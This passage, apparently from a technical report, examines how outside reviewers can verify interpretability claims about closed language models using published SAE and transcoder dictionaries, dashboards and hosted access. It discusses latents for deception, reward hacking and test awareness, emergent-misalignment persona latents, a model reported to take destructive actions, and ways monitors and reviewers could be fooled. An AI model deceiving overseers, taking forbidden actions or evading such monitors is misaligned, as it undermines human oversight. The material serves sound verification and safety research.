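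The real block's output in step 4 is the most informative measurement, because latent 2,077 is a unit of the transcoder and the real block may compute nothing like it. Suppose the latent's strength falls from 7 to 5 and its decoder column is (0.8, 0.6). If no other latent at that layer changes, the transcoder predicts that the block's output will change by −2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.6, −1.2). If the real output changes by about that much, the latent describes something the block does. If it changes by (−0.1, 0.2), the link exists only in the transcoder.

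*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes such a test, using the choice of "an" before "accountant" mentioned earlier. When a Qwen-3 model chose correctly, setting the latents for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. When it chose incorrectly, multiplying the strengths of those latents by five made "an" much more likely, and multiplying random latents did not help. Neither edit had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

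With the other latents frozen, the edits had much weaker effects, and multiplying the planning latents hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore runs through intermediate latents that promote "a" or "an", and a reviewer who looked only at the direct weight from "accountant" to "an" would have missed it. A university group could run these tests, which need at least 40 gigabytes of GPU memory. The study recommends three terabytes of disk space for the models, transcoders and graphs.

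### Reading a latent from the model's weights

A weight between two latents can't show how a latent affects attention, but the model's own weights can. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked out what SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B do without running any text. They made three comparisons for each latent:

- its encoder direction with the model's word vectors, to find the tokens that would switch it on
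- its decoder column with the output matrix, to find the tokens that it promotes
- its decoder column with the next layer's attention weights, to find whether it changes what a token looks for (its query) or how strongly it attracts attention (its key)

Liu and Deng counted a latent as "semantic" if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. By this test, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models promote a coherent set of tokens. The exact share means little because it depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. For the 2B model, it ranges from 50% with loose cut-offs to 10% with strict ones.

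The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, almost no early latents promote a coherent set of tokens, but more than half do at the last layer. Many encoders match word vectors in the early layers, but almost none do after the first third of the model. A reviewer who judged an early Llama latent only by the words it promotes would often find noise, even if the latent reliably responded to a particular input word.

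To test the predictions, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic latents at each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama. As a control for each one, they switched off a non-semantic latent from the same layer that had a decoder column of similar length and fired at the same position in the same text. Switching off the semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. This comparison favours the semantic latents because they were chosen for promoting the token being scored, but switching them off also changed the predictions for the whole vocabulary far more. Each test used the text that activates the latent most strongly, so weaker firings may have much less effect.

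The attention results are the most relevant to transcoders. Switching off latents identified from the weights as important for queries changed the corresponding attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off comparable latents. For keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. A latent can therefore matter mainly because it redirects attention, which a weight of the form e_j · d_i doesn't capture. Liu and Deng studied only SAEs, but a transcoder's decoder also writes to the residual stream, so a reviewer with the model's weights can make the same comparison for latent 512. If that latent mostly affects keys, the reviewer should leave attention unfrozen in the link test.

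### Latents that copy a single neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders contribute beyond the MLP block's own neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including those in Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope.

In these models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the input. When strongly active, it responds to roughly one input direction if its output is positive and another if its output is negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units. They counted a transcoder latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a cut-off, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. The table gives their results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cut-off of 0.6.

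| Transcoder | Neuron copies, share of latents | Neuron copies, share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (128K latents) | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The share of firings from neuron copies depends on the cut-off and the layer. With a cut-off of 0.7, averaged over the layers in the second half of each model, neuron copies account for more than half of all firings in seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14% in the one for Qwen 3 1.7B. They are generally much rarer in early layers.

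The next experiment tested whether the latents describe what the block does. The block's Jacobian gives the change in its output for any tiny change in its input. Each active latent contributes the matrix d eᵀ to the transcoder's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the block's. The neuron copies alone reached the same value, and all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

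This matters for latent-to-latent weights because they are built from the same encoder and decoder directions. If latent 2,077 is not a neuron copy, the weight into it may describe the transcoder accurately but the block poorly. However, the Jacobian describes only tiny changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the other latents predict the effect of larger edits, such as switching a latent off, so a reviewer would have to run the link test to find out.

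Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds. For TopK transcoders with about 262,000 latents, roughly 21,000 recurred in the second run, and most of those were neuron copies. From this they argue that only neuron copies correspond stably to something in the model. But their JumpReLU transcoders of the same width had about 67,000 recurring latents and only 13,000 neuron copies, so at least 54,000 latents recurred without copying a neuron. They acknowledge these latents but don't explain them. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU.

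Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons at layer 18. In the wider Llama Scope transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the activation, 63 of which have decoders closely aligned with one of those neurons. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, so they seem to matter once the others are gone.

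Latents that don't copy a neuron can also represent things that no single neuron does. For 1,500 common two-word phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase in Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the neuron. In another example, a latent that fired only on "red" was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, each of which also responded to other words. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such combinations as units.

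Cross-layer transcoders raise further doubts. In two public ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This finding is reported as preliminary, and it doesn't show that the links to later layers are wrong, since a latent that summarises several layers need not resemble a neuron in any one of them. Until someone tests the cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, a reviewer should check each important link by switching off the earlier latent.

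In the running example, the reviewer can use the model's weights to compare latents 512 and 2,077 with every neuron at their layers in seconds. If latent 2,077 copies a neuron, the reviewer can switch off that neuron and see whether the denials change, without relying on the transcoder. The reviewer should also check the neuron's activity, because in Gemma 3 4B the typical copy fires only about a third as often as its neuron. A report that latent 2,077 stayed inactive in a conversation could therefore be true even if the neuron was active throughout.

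## What can be checked when the dictionary is public and the model is not

Reviewers need the model's weights to replace an MLP block, switch off a neuron or read a latent on a new conversation. The developer of a closed model could publish a dictionary without the weights and still claim to have opened the model to inspection. Developers of closed models have mostly published less than a dictionary: pages on selected latents, papers on particular findings and short passages in safety reports.

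### Pages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, Anthropic reported training SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The report later came out as a preprint, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). It identifies each latent by the size of its dictionary and its number within that dictionary. Willison's blog post about the report, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, picks out examples including 1M/847723, for sycophantic praise, and 34M/19922975, for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind. Outsiders therefore know exactly which latent Anthropic means, but they have no file to look it up in.

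A reader can still dispute a latent's label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outsider's notes on the report, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. The critic didn't need access to the model because Anthropic's report covered weaker activations as well as the strongest ones.

Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this latent turned up. This is a rare case of outsiders observing a latent's effect on a closed model. They could confirm that the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge, but a hidden instruction or extra training could have produced much the same conversations.

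OpenAI released a viewer for its GPT-4 latents but not the dictionary. Its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), shows a latent labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", with passages about imperfect parents, programming languages with warts and corrupt churches. The label fits these passages, but OpenAI also warns that many latents have no clear pattern or respond to unrelated text, and that it had no good way to check interpretations.

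Gao and colleagues trained this dictionary on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. They cut the text into 64-token pieces, so the training data contained no activations from late in a long conversation. The dictionary is therefore unlikely to contain a latent for lies that contradict something 2,000 tokens earlier.

### What GPT-4's dictionary loses

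When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstruction into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on "loss recovered". That score looks far better because its baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which is a very weak baseline.

Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure for this reason, and OpenAI's announcement lists it among the limitations. A developer trying to flatter its dictionary would have quoted 98.2% instead, so the compute figure is fairly believable. Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute either figure. Even with GPT-4's weights, a reviewer would need the losses of smaller models from the same series to recompute the compute figure.

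Outsiders can at least check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, where M is the number of latents and k is the number active per token:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 16 million latents and 128 active, the two terms come to about 0.05 and 0.18, so the formula predicts an FVU of 0.23. The second term doesn't depend on the number of latents, so if the formula holds at larger sizes, adding latents would not bring the FVU below 0.18 at that sparsity. If OpenAI later claimed an FVU of 0.10 for a similar GPT-4 dictionary, a reviewer could ask what had changed. The formula comes from measurements that only OpenAI can repeat.

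### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each latent's average activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and took the 1,000 that had increased the most. Then they steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

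The strongest latent was #10, the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the usual test for misalignment still scored 0%. If that generalises, the latent would give an early warning that behavioural tests don't. Outsiders are least able to check this result, because they can fine-tune a model through a company's public service and see whether it becomes malicious, but they can't see whether the latent's activity rises while the behaviour stays the same.

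Wang and colleagues published the ten latents' labels, promoted words and example texts, along with the dictionary's training settings and a chart of the cosine similarities between decoder columns. A reviewer can compare each label with its example texts. The web texts shown for latent #10 are a transcript of wartime pilots joking about shooting at mansions, a sarcastic history of the Texas oil industry and a news item about an award for sexist remarks. They fit "offensive remarks, quoted or reported" at least as well as "toxic persona". The chat examples, such as a role-played career counsellor who ignores ethics, support the word "persona" better, as do the steering experiments, which outsiders can't repeat.

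Even if OpenAI published a dictionary, a reviewer would need a key to match the latent numbers in these papers to positions in the file. Wang and colleagues number each latent by how much its activity increased, so #10 is a rank, not a position in the dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by their estimated effect on bad answers, and their #10 is a latent whose decoder column lies close to the word "pathetic". Wang and colleagues' #269, "scathing review", also promotes "pathetic", and it may or may not be the same latent.

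OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, uses negative numbers for the latents whose activity fell. Turning up #-1, the "assistant persona", brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. The page lists the words that ten such latents promote, and some lists fit their labels better than others. The "sad news" latent promotes "tragic" and "devastating", while the "planning advice" latent promotes "Bois", "reportedly" and "Lass". The dictionary reads a middle layer, where promoted words are often noise, so the mismatch doesn't refute the label, but the label then depends on example texts that OpenAI chose.

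Work on open-weight models gives some independent support. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar latents in Llama and Qwen, and its SAEs have dashboards on Neuronpedia. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most after bad fine-tuning. In every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and those for refusal and empathetic language fell. But most of the 400 seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or single tokens. Reviewers could not learn this from a published list of ten latents that passed a steering test.

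These results make OpenAI's account of GPT-4o more plausible, since other models seem to change in a similar way. They can't confirm any particular figure for GPT-4o, such as the 5%.

### Interpretability claims in system cards

A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a long section on the model's internals, including how its representations changed during training and the effects of suppressing its representations of being tested. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among the "practical tools" that Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment.

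Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's notes on the card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the training and used SAE latents for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), distress and awareness of being tested. This is closer to the running example than the earlier methods were, and a reviewer would want to know how often the deception latents miss lies.

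Anthropic states in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". To test the claim about awareness, a reviewer would have to know which latents fired and how often they also fire during harmless actions that involve similar words. A transcript about deleting files without permission contains many words about rules and permission, and a latent could fire on those words whether or not the model represents its own action as wrong.

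Claims about a closed model's internals matter more when behavioural tests become less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and draws partly on interpretability research to assess the risk as low. Three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release. The public can try to reproduce a chatbot's strange behaviour, but cannot repeat a measurement of a closed model's activations.

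### Files that fit any reported loss

Suppose a developer publishes the whole dictionary for a closed model and makes a claim about its reconstruction scores. A reviewer can read every weight but can't recompute the scores, because they also depend on activations that only the model can produce.

A dictionary's reconstruction error depends on the activations it is given, as an example with two latents shows. The encoder rows and decoder columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation function is ReLU, and all offsets are zero. Given the activation (3, 4), the dictionary returns (3, 4) with no error. Given (−3, −4), both latents stay off and it returns (0, 0), so the squared error is 25, the squared length of the activation.

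If half of the model's activations are (5, 1) and half are (1, 5), the FVU is 0. If the signs are reversed, so that the activations are (−5, −1) and (−1, −5), the squared error is 26 on each and the variance is 8, which gives an FVU of 3.25. For a mixture in which a share p of the activations has reversed signs, the result is

FVU = 26p / (26 − 18(1 − 2p)²)

With p = 0.1 this is 0.18, and with p = 0.5 it is 0.50. Any value between 0 and 3.25 is possible for some p, so the file is consistent with any score the developer might report in that range.

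The file provides even less information about the loss increase, which also depends on the layers after the dictionary. A dictionary that gets the second entry of the activation completely wrong doesn't raise the loss if later layers don't use that entry, but even a small error could ruin the model's predictions if they depend on it heavily.

A real dictionary is a little more informative than this, because training usually puts the offset b_dec near the average activation. If b_dec is (3, 3), a reviewer who trusted the developer to have trained the dictionary normally could conclude that activations like (−3, −4) are rare. But the review is meant to test the developer's claims, and a developer can write any numbers into b_dec.

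### Rotating the dictionary

Even a correct and complete dictionary doesn't reveal what any of its directions mean. Let R be a rotation, meaning a matrix that turns every vector without changing lengths or angles. Replace the activations and the dictionary as follows, and keep b_enc and the thresholds:

x′ = R x

W_enc′ = W_enc Rᵀ

W_dec′ = R W_dec

b_dec′ = R b_dec

Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, so RᵀR cancels out. The encoder now computes

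W_enc′ x′ + b_enc = W_enc RᵀR x + b_enc = W_enc x + b_enc

which is exactly what it computed before. Every latent fires on the same tokens at the same strength. The reconstruction becomes R x̂, and its distance from R x equals the old distance from x.

In the first small dictionary, the activation (3, 4) switched on only the third latent, with a strength of 4. That latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and offset −1. A quarter turn sends each vector (a, b) to (−b, a), so the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the direction becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Adding the offset gives a strength of 4 again, and the squared error is again 1.

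The third latent promoted "war" in the invented vocabulary only because the model's output matrix had the row (2, 1) for that word. If that row had belonged to "tea", the same latent in the same dictionary file would have promoted "tea". A direction's effect depends on the word vectors and later layers, which are part of the model. A developer could therefore swap the labels "deception" and "baking recipes" without changing any numbers in the file.

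In real models, some orientations of the activation space are more natural than others. Normalisation steps treat each entry of the activation separately, and in some models a few entries have far larger values than the rest. A reviewer might recognise such entries in a published dictionary, but this would not connect any latent with a concept.

### What the files do show

Whatever survives the rotation, a reviewer can measure from the dictionary alone:

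- **Size of the activation.** This is the number of entries in each encoder row.
- **Width.** The number of rows is the number of latents, including dead ones. The width alone can exaggerate a dictionary's coverage, since Gao and colleagues give the number of live latents in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary as only 12 million, while about 7% of their own 16 million were dead.
- **Sparsity, for TopK dictionaries.** The setting k caps the number of active latents and in practice nearly equals L0. Wang and colleagues used 64. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, L0 depends on the activations.
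- **Thresholds and offsets.** These show how large an activation must be before a latent can fire.
- **Near-duplicates and relative geometry.** Rotation preserves every cosine similarity between latents.
- **Changes between two versions.** If the developer updates the dictionary, a reviewer can compare the files latent by latent.

The thresholds are useful for catching a latent that is silent by construction. A latent with encoder row w, offset b and threshold θ fires only if w · x + b > θ. The dot product w · x can't exceed the length of w times the length of x, so the activation must be longer than

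(θ − b) / ‖w‖

Suppose most latents in the dictionary need an activation of length 20 to 60 to fire, and latent 8,041 needs one of length 4,000. The developer's statement that latent 8,041 never fired would probably be true but uninformative. The reviewer doesn't know how long the model's activations are. But if some were longer than 4,000, many of the other latents would probably fire on them, and the developer should be able to explain the difference.

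The same calculation can be used to compare versions of a dictionary. If the minimum length for latent 8,041 doubles between two versions while the minimum lengths for other latents stay the same, the developer has made this latent harder to activate. If all the minimum lengths double, the more likely reason is a change in scaling or a new model with larger activations.

Relative geometry can show which other latents the developer should have reported. Suppose that latent 12,306 points in almost the same direction as latent 8,041 and has a lower threshold. It would then fire on some activations where 8,041 doesn't, so the reviewer should ask whether it also stayed inactive in the safety test. Weaker similarities can matter too, as the absorption example showed. When activations have thousands of entries, two random directions almost never have a similarity above 0.1, so a latent with a similarity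 of 0.2 to latent 8,041 might have absorbed some kinds of lie. The reviewer could list such latents but couldn't test them without the model.

For transcoders, the weight e_j · d_i between latents in two layers also does not change under rotation. A reviewer can calculate it from the files if the developer has folded the normalisation weights into them. The reviewer still could not check the claim about latents 512 and 2,077, because that link depends on attention weights that the developer has not released.

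Many published claims combine one quantity from the dictionary with several from the model. To estimate how much a latent contributed to a bad answer, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where d is the decoder column, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g measures how the loss on that answer changes with the activation. They report that a "provocative" latent had the highest score for two different kinds of misbehaviour. A public dictionary would supply d. The reviewer would lack the other three.

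### Adding dashboards

If the developer also publishes a dashboard for every latent, a reviewer can test whether the dashboards match the dictionary files. The simplest test is to compare the activations on each dashboard with the latent's threshold. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 4.5 can't fire at a strength of 2.1, so if its dashboard shows such a firing, the dashboard comes from a different dictionary or uses a different scale.

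The firing frequencies of all latents on the same text must also sum to L0. In a TopK dictionary with 2.1 million latents and k = 64, they sum to 64 or slightly less, and the average latent fires on 0.003% of tokens. If the published frequencies sum to 40, some are missing or too low. The test won't catch a single false page, because reporting 0% for a latent that really fires on 0.05% of tokens would change the total by only 0.0005.

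Promoted words allow a stricter test. A word's score for a latent is the dot product of the latent's decoder column, which the reviewer has, and the word's row in the output matrix, which the reviewer lacks. In the small dictionary, the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 2 and 1 for "war", so the row for "war" must be (2, 1), and the third latent, (0.6, 0.8), must score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If its page shows 0.5, at least one of the three scores is wrong.

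In a model with 5,376 entries per activation, such as Gemma 3 27B, a reviewer would need one word's scores for 5,376 latents to work out that word's row of the output matrix, and a few more scores to test the result. Dashboards usually list only the ten or so strongest words for each latent, so few words would appear on enough pages. A developer could publish the full score tables, but this would reveal the output matrix, which is part of the model's weights. A dishonest developer could also invent a matrix and calculate every score from it, so the test is better at catching careless errors than deliberate deception.

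Reviewers can also check whether latents with similar vectors have related labels. Wang and colleagues' similarity chart shows that the four most similar of their ten latents all concern sarcasm, as expected if the labels are roughly right. With the dictionary, a reviewer could recompute the chart and extend it to each latent's nearest neighbours. A "deception" latent surrounded by latents for baking would look suspicious. But the neighbours' labels also come from the developer, so this check would not catch a developer that labelled a whole cluster of latents about fraud trials "deception".

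Reviewers could also try to match the closed model's latents with those of a labelled dictionary for an open model by comparing their patterns of similarity, but this looks unpromising. Paulo and Belrose found limited overlap even between dictionaries trained on the same activations, and dictionaries for two different models would presumably share less.

### Which model the dictionary belongs to

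A developer could publish a good dictionary with accurate dashboards for a model that nobody uses. This need not be dishonest, because companies often train a dictionary once and apply it to later versions. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining text and the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to chat versions. They expected this to work because the fine-tuning was brief, and warned that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. For Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party notes, describes an SAE trained at about two-thirds of the model's depth, on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. If training continued after the snapshot, the released model may have acquired features that the SAE has no latents for.

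A product may also run more than one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so one dictionary could serve both. But when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, writes the reply, and Opus 5 replies to blocked biology requests. A dictionary for Fable's own model would give no information about those replies, even though the user is still using Fable.

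Reviewers can sometimes show that a public dictionary doesn't belong to a particular closed model. For each next token, a model scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying its output matrix by an activation with n entries. However many of these score lists a reviewer collects, they span at most n dimensions. If the public service reveals enough of the scores, a standard calculation finds how many dimensions the lists span, which gives an estimate of n. Researchers estimated n for some closed models in 2024. If the estimate is 4,096 and the published encoder rows have 5,376 entries, the dictionary doesn't belong to that model.

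Equal sizes prove little, because different models can share a size, as can all versions of one model. A dictionary for the base model, the chat model or last year's snapshot would pass the size check. Reviewers could not tell these dictionaries apart by measuring the files unless the developer had published another dictionary for a known version. Even then, a close resemblance would show only that the two dictionaries are related.

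### What the developer gives away

Publishing the dictionary reveals the model's exact activation size, which competitors could combine with a guess at the number of layers to estimate how many parameters the model has. A developer can't easily withhold the activation size while publishing the rest, because it can be calculated from the file size and the number of latents. For example, a dictionary with 2.1 million latents and 5,376 entries per activation has about 22.6 billion encoder and decoder weights, or 45 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Outsiders have already estimated the size of some closed models, so the disclosure may do those developers little harm.

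Labels and dashboards could reveal more, such as which languages, technical fields or kinds of conversation the dictionary represents in detail. If the company uses certain latents as a live monitor, the example texts would also help people find wording that doesn't activate them.

A developer worried mainly about leaked activations could apply a secret rotation to the dictionary before publishing it. An outsider who obtained some activations then couldn't run the dictionary on them. The reviewer would lose almost nothing, because the rotation doesn't change any of the measurements above. The developer would have to disclose the rotation to anyone who later tested the dictionary on the real model.

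### Latent 8,041 in a closed model

Suppose the chat model from the safety report is closed, but the developer has published the SAE and a dashboard for each latent. A reviewer can confirm that latent 8,041 exists, that its threshold is typical and that its dashboard is consistent with the SAE file. The reviewer might also find three close neighbours that the report omits.

A reviewer cannot test the claim that the latent never fired, because the file contains no record of any conversation. Readers will conclude from the claim that the model does not deceive, and a reviewer who can chat with the model can test that conclusion. If the reviewer sets up situations like the deleted folder and catches the model lying, then the model can deceive, whether or not the latent fired. But a developer could reply that the safety test contained no such lies.

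Each column in the table adds to the material in the columns before it. "Text access" means the reviewer can send prompts and read the replies.

| Question | Dictionary only | Plus dashboards | Plus text access | Plus the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the latent ever fire? | Only if its threshold is out of line | Yes, if the firings shown are real | Same | Yes |
| Does the dictionary have the claimed L0? | For TopK | Compare with the sum of the frequencies | Same | Yes |
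| Are FVU and loss increase as claimed? | No | No | No | Yes, on similar text |
| How often does the latent fire? | No | The developer's figure only | Same | Yes, on similar text |
| Does the label fit? | No | Only for the texts shown | Same | Yes, on new texts |
| Does the latent affect the model's replies? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the model lie in situations like those tested? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
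| Did the latent stay silent in the safety test? | No | No | No | Only with the developer's conversations |
| Does the dictionary belong to the deployed model? | No | No | Can rule out a wrong size | Yes, if these are the deployed weights |

A reviewer who has both the weights and access to the public service can also test the condition in the last row by giving both the same prompts, with random sampling switched off where the service allows it, and comparing the replies. Occasional differences could come from hardware or hidden instructions. If the replies differ on most prompts, the reviewer is probably studying a different model from the one the public uses.

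## Ways to give reviewers access without publishing the weights

The developer of a closed model can let outsiders test a dictionary without sending them the weights. It can return a few numbers per token, run experiments for the reviewer, let reviewers work inside the company, or prove cryptographically that a score came from a particular model. These arrangements differ in which false claims they can expose and in how a dishonest developer could still cheat.

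### Latent strengths for the reviewer's texts

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer sends texts and names some latents. The developer runs the texts through the model and the dictionary, then returns how strongly each named latent activates on every token. For one latent and a 1,000-token conversation, the reviewer receives 1,000 numbers.

This is enough to test the label in the running example. The reviewer sends the 400 conversations from the earlier invented table. If the developer returns strengths that match the table, those strengths refute the claim that latent 8,041 tracks deception. The reviewer could also send public web text to detect a badly wrong firing frequency. The claim that the latent stayed inactive in the safety test is harder to check, because a developer that lied about the result can return zeros again even if it hands over those conversations.

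The lies should come from the model itself, so the reviewer has to collect them through the public chat service. The service may put hidden instructions before each conversation. Feature activations depend on every earlier token, so they may differ from those in the original conversation if the developer runs the transcript without these instructions. The reviewer should ask the developer to include the same instructions, even if the developer keeps them secret.

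A dishonest developer could skip the dictionary and instead have a language model read each text and return high strengths wherever it finds a lie. The reviewer can catch a careless version of this trick by sending two versions of a story, as separate requests, that are identical except that one ends in a lie and the other in the truth. In a standard language model, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the strengths must match, apart from rounding, until the endings differ. If they differ earlier, they didn't come from a normal run of the model. A developer that computes real strengths on an older, better-behaved model would still pass this check.

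The developer also has to decide how many latents to return. If it returns the strength of every active latent, the reviewer can run the strengths through the public decoder and rebuild most of each activation. With an FVU of 0.2, the rebuilt activations account for 80% of the variance. Returning only latent 8,041 reveals far less, but then the reviewer can't discover that latent 12,306 fires on the lies. As a compromise, the developer could run the search itself and return the indices of the 20 latents that best separate the lies from the true statements.

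### Raw activations

To compute FVU, the reviewer needs the activations themselves. An activation with 5,376 entries is about 11 kilobytes at 16 bits per entry, so the activations for a million tokens take up about 11 gigabytes. The reviewer runs the public encoder and decoder on the activations and computes L0 and FVU just as for an open-weight model.

Raw activations also let the reviewer train a linear probe for lying and compare it with latent 8,041, or look for lies that no latent detects. The reviewer could train a second dictionary on activations from 110 million tokens, the amount used for each SAE in the code-domain Qwen suite. The download would be about 1.2 terabytes.

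Reviewers still can't measure the loss increase, because it depends on the layers after the dictionary. The developer could solve this by letting reviewers send back the reconstructed activations. The developer would then insert them, run the remaining layers and report the new loss. Reviewers could use the same service to test the effect of switching off latent 8,041.

The developer can still fake the activations, and a public dictionary makes this easier. Take the small JumpReLU dictionary from the beginning, with a threshold of 4.5 for every latent. For the activation (4, 3), only the third latent fires, with a strength of 4.8, and the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.96. The developer could instead send (3.44, 3.42), which is halfway between the activation and its reconstruction. The third latent still fires alone at 4.8, so L0 doesn't change, but the squared error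 drops to 0.49. The reviewer would calculate the FVU correctly from the fake activations, but it would be wrong for the real ones.

### Models that someone else hosts

A reviewer can run, switch off and steer latents on a model that someone else hosts, though most hosted models offer only prompts and replies. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides this access to open-weight models, which helps researchers who lack the hardware to run a large one. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes how users write an experiment with the NNsight software library, which turns it into a graph of operations on the model's internals. NDIF's servers carry out the operations, so large activations don't have to be sent to the user. Many users can share one running copy of the model.

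With this kind of access to a closed model, a reviewer could measure the loss increase, check the label and run the on-and-off test on the 24 conversations in which latent 8,041 fired on a lie. The developer could also limit what leaves its servers, for example by returning the FVU over a million tokens, which is a single number, instead of 11 gigabytes of activations. The service would have to refuse any experiment that returns weights and limit total output, because a user could extract a lot through many small requests.

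*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system for giving reviewers access to closed models. It would combine secure hardware, a standard interface that returns measurements but no weights, and a controlled output channel that limits how much information anyone can extract. NDIF wasn't built to keep a model secret, so its success with open-weight models doesn't show that the proposed system will work.

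The reviewer would still have to trust that the hosted model is the deployed one. The developer could also watch the experiments. If it learned which lies the reviewer uses, it could adjust the next version of the model or dictionary to do well on them.

Goodfire's tools show other weaknesses of hosted access. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public demo in September 2024 that let anyone chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing the strength of latents at layer 19. An API for Llama 3.3 70B followed in December. Besides removing harmful latents, Goodfire filtered user inputs and model outputs that broke its content rules, so a reviewer might have been unable to run some test conversations.

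In February 2026, Goodfire deprecated the demo and the API. Anyone who used them in a review can still repeat the work, because Meta publishes the Llama weights and Goodfire has released the SAEs behind its API. If the developer of a closed model withdrew such a service, nobody outside could repeat the tests. A reviewer should get a written commitment on how long the service will run, and save every result.

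Goodfire found that its SAE often contained several "echo" latents that respond to similar inputs. Turning up one of them was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour frequently took changes to several. If switching off latent 8,041 alone doesn't reduce lying in the on-and-off test, the reviewer would need to switch off its near-duplicates too before concluding that the concept has no influence.

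### Reviewers inside the company

Reviewers on the developer's premises could in principle run every test that an open-weight model allows. They could also read the original safety conversations and ask how many dictionaries the developer trained before it chose one to publish. Asking this would expose selective reporting, which the remote arrangements cannot reliably do.

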